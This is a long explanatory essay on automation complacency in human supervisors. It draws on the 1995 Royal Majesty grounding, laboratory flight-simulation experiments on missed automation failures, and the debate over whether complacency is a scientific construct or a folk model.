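# Complacency in human-automation interaction: behavioural failure or rational reliance?

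## What complacency means when people supervise automation

Automation complacency, a term from aviation safety and engineering psychology, means monitoring an automated system less than some standard requires, usually with the result that the person in charge misses a failure or notices it late. Investigators first applied the word to airline crews, and researchers have since extended it to ships' officers, drivers of partly automated cars and people who check the output of AI systems. Some researchers treat complacency as a measurable shortfall in attention, others treat it as the sensible habit of not rechecking what has always worked, and a few regard the term as a way of blaming whoever was on duty.

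### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

On 9 June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston with 1,509 people aboard. At 22:25 the next evening, in clear weather and a calm sea, it ran onto a shoal ten miles east of Nantucket Island, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody was injured, but the accident cost about $7 million in repairs and lost revenue.

The US National Transportation Safety Board's official report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), traces the error to a cable that lay unprotected across the roof of the bridge. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable pulled away from the GPS antenna and the receiver lost its satellites. As designed, the receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from the ship's speed and heading without correcting for wind or current. It gave a one-second series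 of chirps and displayed two codes, SOL and DR, which stayed on its screen. The autopilot's makers had not programmed it to recognise the change, so it kept steering by the estimates as if they were satellite fixes while wind and sea carried the ship west.

The autopilot had an alarm for this kind of problem. It made its own position estimate by dead reckoning and sounded a loud warning if the GPS position differed from that estimate by more than 200 metres. Without a satellite signal, however, both estimates came from the same compass and speed log, so they matched and the alarm did not sound.

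The crew had about 34 hours to notice that the GPS position was wrong. The officers plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver, so the chart always agreed with the electronic map. A separate radio navigation system, Loran-C, was working and would have given them the true position. Two officers testified that they compared it with the GPS from time to time, but the Board concluded that nobody had done so deliberately. On the last evening the chief officer picked up a radar target when and where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. Glare from the setting sun kept him from confirming it by eye, and it was probably a different buoy, 15 miles from the one he expected. The second officer, who relieved him, never saw the next buoy in the lane but told the master that he had. He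 later testified that he said this because he had "checked the GPS and was on track". When lookouts reported a yellow light, then high red lights, then blue and white water dead ahead, he acknowledged the reports but took no action.

The Board divided the probable cause among the officers' "overreliance" on the automation, the cruise line's failure to train them in it, the design of the bridge system and its procedures, and the second officer's inaction. The Board's analysis includes the word "complacency" only in a footnote, in the title of a psychology paper. Others would readily have used it. The Flight Safety Foundation (2010), for example, defines automation complacency as over-relying on automation, trusting it excessively and then failing to stay vigilant.

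All this could easily be called negligence. The master's posted orders required officers to call him at once if a navigation mark failed to appear on time, but the second officer misinformed him. The depth alarm, which the crew normally set to 3 metres at sea, was set to zero for the whole voyage. At its usual setting, it might have sounded as much as 40 minutes before the grounding. Seafarers learn early not to depend on a single source of position. *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal, Part II*, in the trade magazine Professional Mariner, argued that the Board had been too easy on the crew and complained of "a focus on automation to the virtual exclusion of basics".

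In *On Your Watch*, Lützhöft and Dekker (2002) describe events as the officers on the bridge saw them, on the principle that "people do reasonable things given their knowledge, their goals, their limited resources". GPS had worked well for years. Earlier losses of signal had lasted a few minutes and had been obvious, because the map jumped about and the alarm went off. This time the map did not jump, and the only sound was a chirp, which came while the crew were busy dropping the harbour pilot. The receiver stood behind a curtain at the back of the bridge, and its two warning codes were about one-sixth the size of the position figures beside them. Officers who checked the screen for a position still found one. Lützhöft and Dekker distinguish data that hindsight shows were available from data that someone could have observed at the time, and they put the two codes in the first group. The Board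 partly shared this view, finding that the officers may have thought a second source unnecessary because the GPS had proved reliable over three and a half years.

The charitable reading is much stronger for the first thirty hours than for the last two. A tiny code on a screen behind a curtain is easy to miss, but an officer who reports a buoy he has not seen knows that something he expected is absent. The second officer also had far less than three and a half years of experience with this GPS. He had joined the company on 1 May and had stood watches alone for less than three weeks, so his confidence in the system must have come largely from his colleagues, who had trained him on the job.

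### Supervising a reliable machine

The officers' work was supervisory control, in which a machine performs the task and a person watches it and steps in when needed. The machine's reliability is the share of occasions on which it works correctly, or the length of time it does so. An automation failure is an occasion on which it does the wrong thing or fails to detect what it should. The *Royal Majesty* had both kinds, since the autopilot steered by bad data and the alarm missed the discrepancy. Supervisors cannot watch everything at once, so they sample, which means they switch their attention between sources of information. An officer checking instruments in the chart room, for example, cannot also watch the radar or look out of the window.

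People can sample an instrument often and still miss what it shows. If the officers kept to their hourly routine, they read the GPS screen more than thirty times while it displayed the warning codes. Twelve years earlier, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them fill in a log. She observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are".

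Bainbridge's larger argument concerns the work left to people after engineers automate a task. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check its work. Bainbridge thought this was difficult for two reasons. First, the operator must know how the system should be behaving at each moment, which requires special training or displays. Second, when a computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster and by more exact criteria, the operator cannot verify its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the engineers brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate, it is hard to see what qualifies human judgement to overrule it, and Bainbridge concluded that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task."

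Bainbridge recommended alarms, the obvious remedy, but she thought operators would not notice the failure of an alarm system that had run acceptably for a long time. In its manual for the *Royal Majesty*'s system, the autopilot's manufacturer warned that a navigator might lose interest in overseeing equipment that never went wrong, and proposed automating the supervision as well, as the next stage of development.

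### The word's history and its three senses

Complacency entered the technical vocabulary through a coding manual. In 1976 NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System needed categories for sorting the incident reports it collects from pilots and controllers. The manual defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may result in "non-vigilance based on an unjustified ..." (quoted in Prinzel, 2002, *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*). This definition does not mention automation. Because it requires the assumption to be "unjustified", whoever codes a report must decide what the pilot was entitled to assume.

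Five years later Earl Wiener, a human-factors researcher who studied cockpit automation, gave a paper in whose title he questioned whether the term was useful for air safety. Wiener defined complacency as "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Analysts were using the word constantly, and he wanted experiments on complacency so that people could devise countermeasures. In *Complacency*, the safety consultancy Aerossurance credits the same paper with a longer description, in which experience, training and knowledge lead to complacency, which then makes crews hurry through checklists and neglect their instruments.

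These definitions mix three things that can occur separately. Complacency may mean an attitude, such as self-satisfaction or a lack of suspicion, or a behaviour, looking at the automation too seldom. In practice, people also use the word for an outcome, a failure that somebody missed. An officer can feel at ease and still compare two receivers every hour out of habit. Another may distrust the equipment but neglect it because traffic is heavy. A third may monitor well but miss a GPS failure while looking at the radar.

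Investigators usually have evidence of the outcome, but not of the attitude they would like to explain it with. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed on take-off from Detroit because its crew had not extended the flaps and slats, and a warning system that should have alerted them did not work. In its later *Royal Majesty* report, the NTSB wrote that the crew had apparently relied on the warning instead of checking for themselves. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to "complacent reliance". His evidence for the pilots' state of mind is that they did not use the taxi checklist, but a distracted crew might also have skipped it. *Complacency* (2024), an entry in the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, still defines the term as a state of self-satisfaction, but notes that critics object to its imprecision and think it gives an illusion of understanding.

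### The definition of 2010

In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey offered a working definition of complacency that does not refer to attitude. It has three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than "some standard or optimal value", and the shortfall has an observable effect on the system's performance, typically a failure that the person misses or catches late.

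This is an improvement, because researchers can count glances and missed failures but not self-satisfaction. But almost all of the dispute is now about the second part. Saying that someone monitored too little requires a normative standard, a stated rule for how much monitoring would be best, and whether the *Royal Majesty*'s crew were compliant or complacent depends on which rule is applied. The master wanted a plotted position every hour, and the charts suggest that he got it. A company circular required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes but didn't specify how, so an officer sitting in front of the electronic map could claim to be doing so continuously. Good seamanship called for two independent sources, and the crew fell short of that rule from the first afternoon.

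None of these rules is an optimum, either. Calculating one would require knowing how often the GPS fails, how much harm a missed failure does, how fast the ship can drift into danger, and what else goes unwatched while an officer walks to the chart table. The Board made no such calculation. If checking less turned out to be the best use of an officer's attention, it should be called adaptive reliance, which means checking a system less because it has proved reliable and attention is needed elsewhere.

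The third part of the definition makes complacency depend partly on luck. An officer who ignores the Loran-C on a hundred uneventful crossings does not meet the definition, because ignoring it has no observable effect. He does meet it if he behaves the same way on a crossing when a cable comes loose.

### Trust, automation bias and vigilance

Trust is an attitude towards the machine, while complacency in the 2010 sense is something a person does or does not do. Prinzel cites Bonnie Muir, whose research divided trust in machines into expectations, including that the machine will keep behaving as it has and that it will perform competently. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's actual reliability. The *Royal Majesty*'s officers were generally right to think GPS was better than Loran-C, but they could have held that opinion and still compared the positions the two systems gave.

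Automation bias is relying on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. It can lead to errors of omission or commission. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the automation gave no alert, as when the officers took the lack of an alarm to mean that their position was correct. In a commission error, a person acts on automated advice that is wrong. The chief officer made one when he identified a buoy by its agreement with the GPS and told the master that the ship had passed it. He had looked at the radar and towards the buoy, but he gave too much weight to the GPS display. Omission errors are harder to distinguish from complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping.

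The decline of vigilance was known before either idea and does not require automation. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step round a blank dial and report its occasional double jumps. Their detection rate dropped within the first half hour. Bainbridge drew on this work when she wrote that people can attend effectively to a source on which little happens for only about half an hour. Mackworth's observers had no machine to rely on and no other work to do, so their lapses reflect time spent watching. Most researchers now use "complacency" for cases in which a person has other things to attend to and leaves the machine unmonitored.

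### The positions in the dispute

Parasuraman, the engineer Thomas Sheridan and the psychologist Christopher Wickens defended complacency and related notions as constructs, which researchers infer from measurements because they cannot observe them directly. Much of their evidence builds on a 1993 experiment in which Parasuraman and two colleagues counted the automation failures that people missed while busy with other tasks. In this view, complacency is a regular feature of how people divide their attention, and designers can account for it without blaming anyone.

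Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel, who both criticise how their field explains accidents, call complacency a folk model, an everyday explanation that passes as scientific although nobody has broken it down into testable parts. *The ironies of ‘human factors’* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) broadens this criticism, arguing that human-factors engineering has always treated people as unreliable components and tried to remove the human variability that keeps imperfectly designed systems running.

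Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki accepted that monitoring can be measured but denied that missing a failure shows that an operator monitored too little. Even an operator who samples at the best possible rate, whom Moray called eutactic, will sometimes be looking elsewhere when the automation fails. By this standard, to show that the *Royal Majesty*'s officers were complacent, one would have to work out how often an ideal officer would have compared the GPS with the Loran-C, and then show that they did so less often.

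## Complacency measured by missed automation failures

An accident investigator rarely knows how often a crew looked at an instrument, and studies only the voyages that went wrong. In a laboratory, an experimenter can decide when the automation will fail, present everyone with the same failures and count how many each person catches. Psychologists who took up Wiener's call for experiments on complacency mostly used this count to measure it. This gave them an operational definition, which identifies a concept with a procedure for measuring it. By this definition, people are complacent when they detect fewer automation failures than people in a comparison condition.

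### The flight simulation

The best-known of these experiments comes from the Catholic University of America in Washington. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports tests of 40 people on a simplified flight simulation. The main experiment, with 24 participants, had already appeared in a short report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992).

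Participants did three tasks at the same time, in separate windows on one screen. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of its window, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two main tanks at a set level, and watched four engine gauges for temperatures and pressures that went out of range. A computer routine did most of the gauge monitoring.

The pointer on each gauge normally wavered around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, at unpredictable moments, one of the pointers began to waver around a different spot. When the routine detected this malfunction, a red light came on and the computer corrected the fault within four seconds. When the routine failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had to notice the fault and press the right key. The fault disappeared after ten seconds, whether or not the participant had responded.

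Everyone practised all three tasks by hand and then completed four half-hour sessions with the automated monitor. For some participants, the monitor had constant reliability, detecting either 14 of every 16 malfunctions (87.5%) or 9 (56.25%, though later accounts often give 52%). For the others, reliability was variable, switching between these two levels every ten minutes, with half the group starting at the high level and half at the low one. Both conditions averaged about 72%, and in any ten-minute block the variable monitor performed exactly as well as one of the constant ones, so the conditions differed only in whether reliability changed over time.

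The researchers compared steady automation with changeable automation because of a theory from the psychologist Ellen Langer. She proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first meet it, and that each similar encounter strengthens the view. She called this premature cognitive commitment. On this theory, people whose automation always behaved the same way should stop questioning it, while those whose automation changed should keep a more open mind.

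As predicted, participants with variable automation caught 82% of its failures, while those with constant automation caught 33%. The difference was not significant in the first ten-minute block but was significant in each of the eleven that followed. For the last twenty minutes, the experimenters switched the automation off to simulate a total breakdown, leaving participants to detect every malfunction themselves. The constant group improved but still detected fewer malfunctions than the variable group, although both groups had detected them at similar, high rates in manual practice.

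Buying the better detector may not give the best combined performance. If the 33% figure applies to the people with the better constant routine, they and the computer together dealt with about 92% of malfunctions. People with the variable routine reached about 95%, even though that routine was a worse detector on average.

In a second experiment, monitoring the gauges was the only task. Participants detected nearly all the failures, and the reliability of the automated routine made no difference. This rules out explanations such as gauges that were too hard to read or faults that were too brief to catch. The effect also differs from the lapses of Mackworth's observers, who had nothing to do but watch, because people in the flight simulation missed failures when they had other work.

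### High and low reliability

Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants whose routine missed seven malfunctions in sixteen did not catch a significantly different share of its failures from those whose routine missed two, a result they called somewhat surprising. If people watch a machine less because it works well, participants with the less reliable routine should have caught a larger share. Before the final breakdown, each of them had faced seventy automation failures, about one every 86 seconds, compared with twenty for each participant with the more reliable routine. Missing most of seventy failures is hard to attribute to justified confidence in a reliable machine.

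The participants may not have known how bad the poor routine was. Nothing alerted them to the failures they missed, since the green light stayed on and the pointer returned to normal. In ten minutes, someone who caught a third of the poor routine's failures would have seen nine red lights and two or three faults that the computer had missed, so the routine would have seemed about 80% reliable. By the same arithmetic, the good routine would have seemed about 95% reliable. The apparent difference between the two was therefore about half the real one. Still, people had little reason to trust a routine that they could see missing one fault in five.

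A more serious problem is that the study was small. If the groups were equal in size, only six people worked with each constant level of reliability. With two groups of six, a comparison has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for psychology. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect of reliability.

This weakens one of the arguments in the 1992 report. People detect frequent signals better than rare ones, so a sceptic might say that some participants did well simply because their automation failed more often. Parasuraman and colleagues replied that the frequency of failures had made no difference, but a null result from two groups of six cannot support that. Their design gives a better answer, because the constant and variable conditions had the same average number of failures. In the last twenty minutes,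 everyone also faced the same sixteen malfunctions per block, yet the constant group still did worse.

In 1993, May, Molloy and Parasuraman found that people caught more automation failures as reliability fell, although even with poor automation they did worse than people who monitored by hand. A more recent experiment on an updated version of the same simulation also found that people monitored less well when the automation was 90% reliable than when it was 50% reliable.

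*Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), by contrast, found little effect of reliability in a much larger sample. Its 96 participants supervised three automated displays at once, which were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable. Detection was worse under high workload but mostly similar across the displays, and eye tracking showed that people divided their attention about equally among them. However, because each person watched all three displays, the experiment mainly tests whether people divide their attention unevenly within one system. It cannot show whether someone with three excellent displays would watch less closely than someone with three poor ones.

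The same participants were about 2.5 times as likely to overlook an automation miss (no alert for a real problem) as a false alarm. All the failures in the 1993 simulation were misses. In this respect it was a fair model of the *Royal Majesty* accident, in which the crew also had to notice that an alarm had not sounded.

Higher reliability probably does lower detection, at least when one system is much more reliable than another, and the 1993 experiment was probably too small to show it. But average reliability cannot explain all the differences in detection. The strongest finding in this line of research is that detection rates differed by almost fifty percentage points between two groups whose automation was equally reliable on average.

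### Rarer failures, a central display and trained pilots

An engine monitor that missed two faults every ten minutes would not stay in service, whereas the GPS receiver on the *Royal Majesty* had proved reliable for years. To approximate such reliability, Molloy and Parasuraman ran an experiment in 1996 in which the automation failed only once in a half-hour session, either early or late. People who also had other flight tasks were less likely to catch the failure than people who only monitored, and less likely to catch it late in the session than early. This test is more realistic but cruder, because each participant supplies a single hit or miss. It also measures how people react to a first failure, which may differ from their reactions to later ones.

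Another objection to the original simulation was that the gauges sat to one side, away from the two manual tasks, so people might have missed faults just because they were looking at the middle of the screen. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1997), in *Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency*, moved the automated task to the centre. People still caught fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. Distance across the screen is therefore not the main cause, and designers cannot expect to solve the problem by moving the automated display.

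Most participants in these studies had no flying experience, but when Singh and colleagues gave pilots a version of the simulation in 1998, they found much the same pattern. In 2001 Galster and Parasuraman used a more realistic task, in which general-aviation pilots flew a simulated flight on instruments, with or without an automated system that warned of engine trouble. The pilots detected fewer engine malfunctions with the system than when they monitored the engine themselves. Training and experience evidently do not fully prevent such misses. However, an alerting system also gives pilots a reason to look elsewhere, so a comparison with manual monitoring cannot show whether they neglected the engine or sensibly left some of the monitoring to the system.

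In 1999, Dick de Waard and colleagues tested twenty people in a driving simulator on an automated highway, where a system controlled speed and the distance to the car ahead. In one ride the system failed to respond properly to an emergency and the driver had to take over. Only half of the drivers did, and the researchers concluded that automated highways, like other automation, were susceptible to complacency. However, failing to brake is a less direct measure of poor monitoring than missing a gauge fault in the flight simulation. A driver who doesn't brake may have seen the danger and expected the car to deal with it, whereas a participant who missed a gauge had probably not noticed the fault.

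A 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. As the machine took over more of the job, the combined performance of person and machine improved while the automation worked and worsened when it failed. Engineering psychologists call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The meta-analysis confirms that worse performance after failures is a general pattern, but it does not show that complacency is the cause, because people can also perform badly after a failure when they have lost track of the situation or are out of practice.

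### An air traffic experiment with a different result

Before the 1993 paper, Thackray and Touchstone (1989), two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration, looked for complacency and found little evidence of it. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, forty students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. Sixteen aircraft, each labelled with its altitude, moved along two flight paths. The students had to spot any two aircraft at the same altitude on the same path, which meant repeatedly comparing the numbers.

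Half of the students had a computer aid that displayed a message when it detected such a pair. It detected 22 of the 24 pairs that appeared during the session (about 92%), missing one in the first half hour and one near the end. Thackray and Touchstone expected the aided students to rely on it, search less, and get worse as the session went on.

The aid was slightly more reliable than the better routine in the flight simulation, yet the students who used it caught 35 of its 40 failures, and students without an aid caught 36 of the same 40 events. These numbers are too small to rule out a modest effect, but a gap like the one in the 1993 experiment would have been obvious. All the misses in both groups came in the last half hour, which suggests fatigue.

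Thackray and Touchstone thought the instructions might explain the result. They had told the aided students that the computer would probably miss a few conflicts and that backing it up was an important part of their job. In their experience students took these simulations seriously, and both groups reported similar effort and attentiveness afterwards. The 1993 experiments suggest another explanation, that people monitor well when they have no other task, and Thackray and Touchstone's students had only the radar screen to watch. Even the aided students had to keep looking at the aircraft, because the computer did not help them spot altitudes that turned into a row of Xs. Both groups noticed these equally fast.

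The number of missed failures also depends on the time allowed. A conflict stayed on the radar screen for 90 seconds, while a fault in the flight simulation lasted ten. A student who took a minute to work through the aircraft could still score perfectly, so reduced checking would slow responses before it caused misses. This apparently happened on the early failure, where aided students took 28 seconds on average to notice the conflict and unaided students took 14. On the late failure the averages were 26 and 24 seconds, a difference that was not significant, mainly because the unaided students had slowed down. Thackray and Touchstone's experiment therefore contains some evidence that people with an aid searched less at the start, although it is usually remembered as a null result.

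### From missed failures to insufficient monitoring

These studies show that people generally detect fewer automation failures when they have other demanding work than when they only monitor. In the flight simulation, people doing several tasks detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. Parasuraman and colleagues interpreted the lower detection rate under constant reliability as "indicating that the former condition induced 'complacency'". If complacency means monitoring too little, that conclusion also requires evidence that people looked at the gauges less and that they looked less than they should have, and the experimenters measured neither.

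People might have looked and not noticed the failure. The pointers wavered all the time, so someone glancing quickly could see a displaced pointer as it swung through a normal position. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* read their GPS screen every hour without taking in the warning codes. Counting misses cannot distinguish this kind of lapse from a failure to look. The difference affects the choice of remedy, because a clearer gauge would help only someone who looks at it.

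Suppose, though, that every look at the gauges was enough to reveal a fault. Each fault lasted ten seconds, so a person who looked every *T* seconds, with *T* longer than ten, would catch a share of 10/*T*. Catching 33% of the failures then corresponds to a look every 30 seconds, and catching 82% to a look about every 12 seconds. This conversion is rough, because real people look at irregular intervals and need time to respond. But it makes the famous result less damning, because someone who checks four gauges twice a minute while steering and managing fuel does not sound negligent, yet would still miss two failures out of three.

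Whether that person should have looked more often depends on how much the extra looks would have harmed performance on the manual tasks. Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in tracking or fuel management, and argued that the variable group's better monitoring had not come from neglecting those tasks. If so, the constant group could have checked the gauges more often without doing worse on the manual tasks, and its failure to do so would be a real shortfall. This is the experiment's best evidence for complacency in the strict sense, but it is another null result from a small sample. In a companion experiment with the same tasks, fuel-management scores varied so much between people that an apparent benefit of automation did not reach significance, so a modest decline in manual performance could also have gone undetected.

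The instructions also did not specify how often participants should check the gauges. During training, the experimenters asked participants to give all three tasks equal attention. Before the automated sessions, they told participants to focus on tracking and fuel because the computer would now monitor the gauges. They also warned that the routine was not completely reliable and that participants had to catch whatever it missed. A participant who looked at the gauges every 30 seconds and spent the rest of the time on the manual tasks could fairly claim to have followed these instructions.

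## The charge that complacency is a folk model

In the flight simulation, people whose automation behaved steadily caught a third of its failures. Dekker and Hollnagel argued in *Human factors and folk models* (2004) that saying steady automation made people complacent only renames such a result without explaining it. Automation-induced complacency was their main example of a wider weakness they saw in human-factors research, its use of folk models. They argued that such models replace one label with another instead of breaking a large concept into measurable parts, that no evidence can count against them, and that people apply them far beyond the situations they came from.

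Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2008) replied in *Situation awareness, mental workload, and trust in automation*, which set out to defend the three constructs in its title. Complacency is not one of them, so the paper's arguments apply to it only by extension, and one argument counts against it.

### How the quarrel began

The two sides first disagreed about how designers should divide work between people and machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed listing the functions each performed better and assigning the work accordingly. Engineers nicknamed these lists MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, argued that no such list could help, because automating part of a job changes the rest of it, and people have to adapt their skills and routines. They wanted designers to ask of people and machines, "How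 do we make them get along together?"

The "abracadabra" criticism was aimed partly at a framework that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens published in 2000, which classifies automation by the stage of a task it takes over and how much of that stage it performs. In their reply, the three called the criticism a caricature and listed what they considered its factual errors, so they were defending their own work as well as their field's vocabulary.

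This older argument affects how we interpret a missed failure. Dekker and Woods would start from the new job that automation creates, rather than assume that automation only takes away part of the old job and that a miss is a lapse in the little that remains. A navigator who takes bearings has to look out of the window to find the ship's position. On the *Royal Majesty*, a receiver supplied the position, and comparing it with the Loran-C was an extra task from which the officers would almost always have learned nothing new. A person can be blamed for skipping such a task, but whoever designed the job also made it easy to skip.

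Situation awareness is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In *Situation awareness* (1995), the psychologist John Flach called it a "convenient explanation that the general population can easily grasp and embrace" and warned against treating it as something inside an operator's head that causes events. Dekker later applied the warning to complacency. An investigator reasons in a circle if he says a crew lost awareness of their situation because they had become complacent, then cites the loss of awareness to show they were complacent, with no independent evidence for either claim.

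The fault here lies in the evidence. If a recording showed that the crew had stopped comparing their instruments an hour before anything went wrong, the investigator could give a good explanation by saying that they did not know their position because they had stopped checking it. Charles Billings, who had founded the NASA reporting system whose coding manual defined complacency, went further than Flach. "Constructs cannot cause anything!" he told a conference on situation awareness in the mid-1990s. A name has no effects, but the behaviour it refers to may have them. Looking at a gauge only every thirty seconds, for example, will cause someone to miss many ten-second faults.

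### One label for another

The first charge is that calling somebody complacent does not explain why they missed a failure. On this view, an explanation must identify something smaller than the whole event that an observer could find in the person's behaviour and that would lead to the miss. Definitions of complacency only replace the word with another that is just as broad and vague.

SKYbrary's entry on complacency, which sets out the three charges in much the same words as Dekker's textbook *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error*, lists seven definitions from the literature to support this one. Two are the NASA manual's "unjustified assumption" and Wiener's "low index of suspicion". Others equate complacency with overconfidence, with self-satisfaction, with confidence plus contentment, and with a trait that can reduce awareness of danger. These definitions disagree even on whether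 complacency is a belief, a passing feeling or a lasting trait. The seventh defines it as a loss of situation awareness combined with unreadiness to react when the system fails. Using that definition to explain a loss of awareness repeats the circularity Flach described, because the loss is already part of what complacency means.

An air traffic controller's self-satisfaction is no easier to observe than his complacency, and according to SKYbrary's entry, nobody has described a mechanism by which self-satisfaction arises and then reduces vigilance. Some people use the word "complacency" without defining it. Aerossurance repeats Gareth Lock's observation that the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which investigators use to sort the causes of accidents, lists complacency as an adverse mental state but does not define it.

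Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens answered that their constructs are more than labels because researchers can measure them in independent ways, through behaviour, physiology and self-report, with computer models as a supplement. To measure mental workload, for instance, an experimenter can time a pilot's responses to a minor second task, record her heart rate and ask her to rate her effort. If all three change as the flying gets harder, "workload" refers to something beyond any one procedure. Parasuraman and his colleagues also argued that the constructs are distinct from performance. Two pilots may land equally well even though one is close to the limit of what she can handle, and it is useful to know which.

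This answer is good for workload and fair for trust, which an experimenter can ask about before anything has failed. It does not help complacency as the 1993 experiment measured it, because missing failures is performance. Complacency measured this way did not yet meet the 2008 reply's own standard that a construct be distinct from performance. *Human factors and ergonomics* (2025), a recent defence of the discipline, states that the reply "thoroughly debunked" the 2004 critique. That passage concerns situation awareness, for which the claim is at least arguable. The claim is much too strong for complacency, the example on which Dekker and Hollnagel built their case.

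Suppose an operator in the flight simulation misses a brief fault on an engine gauge while she is bringing a fuel tank back to its proper level, the task the experimenters told her to concentrate on. If someone who knows only this says she missed the fault because she was complacent, Dekker and Hollnagel are right to object, because he is only restating that she missed it.

Suppose that a camera recorded where the operator was looking. Her chance of catching a fault is the chance that she looks at the gauge while the fault is there, multiplied by the chance that she recognises the fault when she looks. An operator who looks in time for half of the faults and recognises two-thirds of those will catch one in three, as will an operator who looks in time for only a third of them but recognises every one. Their scores are identical, but the first has trouble reading the gauge and the second looks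 at it too rarely to catch such short faults. The recording could show that an operator missed the fault because she looked at the gauges only once every thirty seconds while she dealt with the fuel. This is the kind of decomposition that the critics asked for, because it explains the miss by a more basic behaviour, it could have turned out false, and its claim about how often she looked would have been just as true had no fault occurred.

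The critics sometimes overlook the first factor in this multiplication, which is whether the operator is looking. SKYbrary's entry reports the argument that detecting a signal depends on how clearly it stands out from the background and how much evidence a person needs before acting, not on how often the person samples. This is true of an operator who is already looking at the gauge, but a clearer pointer helps her little while she is looking at the fuel tank.

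In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey took the decomposition further with a model in which complacency and automation bias result from an interaction between the person, the situation and the automation, with attention playing the central part. Psychologists can measure attention without waiting for an operator to miss something, by tracking her eyes or timing her response to a flash in the corner of the screen. This answers the objection that "attention" is just another vague term. The first charge therefore largely fails once researchers measure monitoring separately from its results. These measurements explain why the operator missed the fault, but they can't show whether looking every thirty seconds was too seldom, and whether she was complacent depends on that too.

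### Whether anything could count against it

Dekker and Hollnagel cite the philosopher Karl Popper in support of the second charge. Popper held that a scientific claim must rule something out, so that researchers who observe the forbidden thing must give up the claim. A concept with no definition in terms of observable behaviour rules nothing out. If complacency is such a concept, no observation could show that a claim about complacency is wrong.

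After an accident, an investigator can describe a crew as complacent whatever the evidence shows. If the crew never looked at an instrument, the investigator can say they were complacent about checking it. If they looked but misread it, they could have been complacent about reading it. If the voice recorder shows that they were worried, they may have been complacent earlier, when worrying would have helped.

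Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied that the demand for falsifiability made no sense. A construct such as workload, they wrote, "is not a statement of fact", and so the falsifiability of the construct itself is "a meaningless notion". Only statements can be true or false, and "workload", like "temperature", is not a statement. "Pilots have a higher workload during landing than in level flight" is a statement, and measurements could show that it is wrong. On this view, Dekker and Hollnagel were wrong to ask that a concept be falsifiable, because only a theory can be.

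The argument that a concept cannot be falsified because it is not a statement of fact is sound, but it would protect any concept. Phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, was not a statement of fact either. Chemists abandoned it because the statements they made with it kept failing, which made the concept useless even though nobody had falsified it. For example, when they found that metals gain weight as they burn, some defenders of phlogiston had to suppose that it had negative weight. A better test of the concept of complacency is therefore whether researchers have used it to make predictions that could fail, and how they responded when some failed.

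The laboratory research does rather well by this test. Thackray and Touchstone published a result that contradicted their own prediction. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported that the effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task, which rules out the simplest theory of complacency, that a dependable machine is enough by itself to make people stop watching it. People with an everyday belief in complacency would probably have kept it after both experiments, because they seldom say in advance what would change their minds.

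Scientists often narrow their theories, which is harmless as long as the narrower theory still makes predictions that could prove false. A sceptic could object that the researchers saved the idea of complacency by narrowing it, since they found none in people with one task and then claimed that it occurs in people with several. But the narrower theory meets the condition, because it predicts that people given more to do should catch fewer of the automation's failures. The 1993 experiments tested this prediction, and so did the later one in which the automation failed only once.

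All these statements are about groups, and the experimenters could compare one condition with another. The second charge is much harder to answer when someone calls a single person complacent. If complacency means missing failures, nothing could show that the operator with the fuel tank was not complacent, because she missed one. If it means looking less often than some comparison group, the camera recording might show that she was not. For example, if she looked at the gauges every twelve seconds all afternoon, more often than nearly everyone else, and the fault happened to start and finish between two looks, then she missed it without being complacent.

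An investigator who had set no standard beforehand could answer that twelve seconds was obviously too long, since she missed the fault. He would again be using the miss as proof of complacency. Measuring how often she looked, separately from whether she missed the fault, therefore answers only part of the second charge. Evidence can now refute the claim that she looked every twelve seconds, but it cannot refute the claim that she looked too seldom until somebody says, without knowing when the fault occurred, how often would have been enough.

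### How far the word stretches

The third charge is that people apply vague concepts too widely. When a concept has no fixed parts, people can't tell which cases fall outside it, so they apply it to whatever looks similar and assume the research findings hold there too, even though nobody has tested them in those settings. SKYbrary warns that before long "you may see 'complacency' and 'loss of situational awareness' everywhere".

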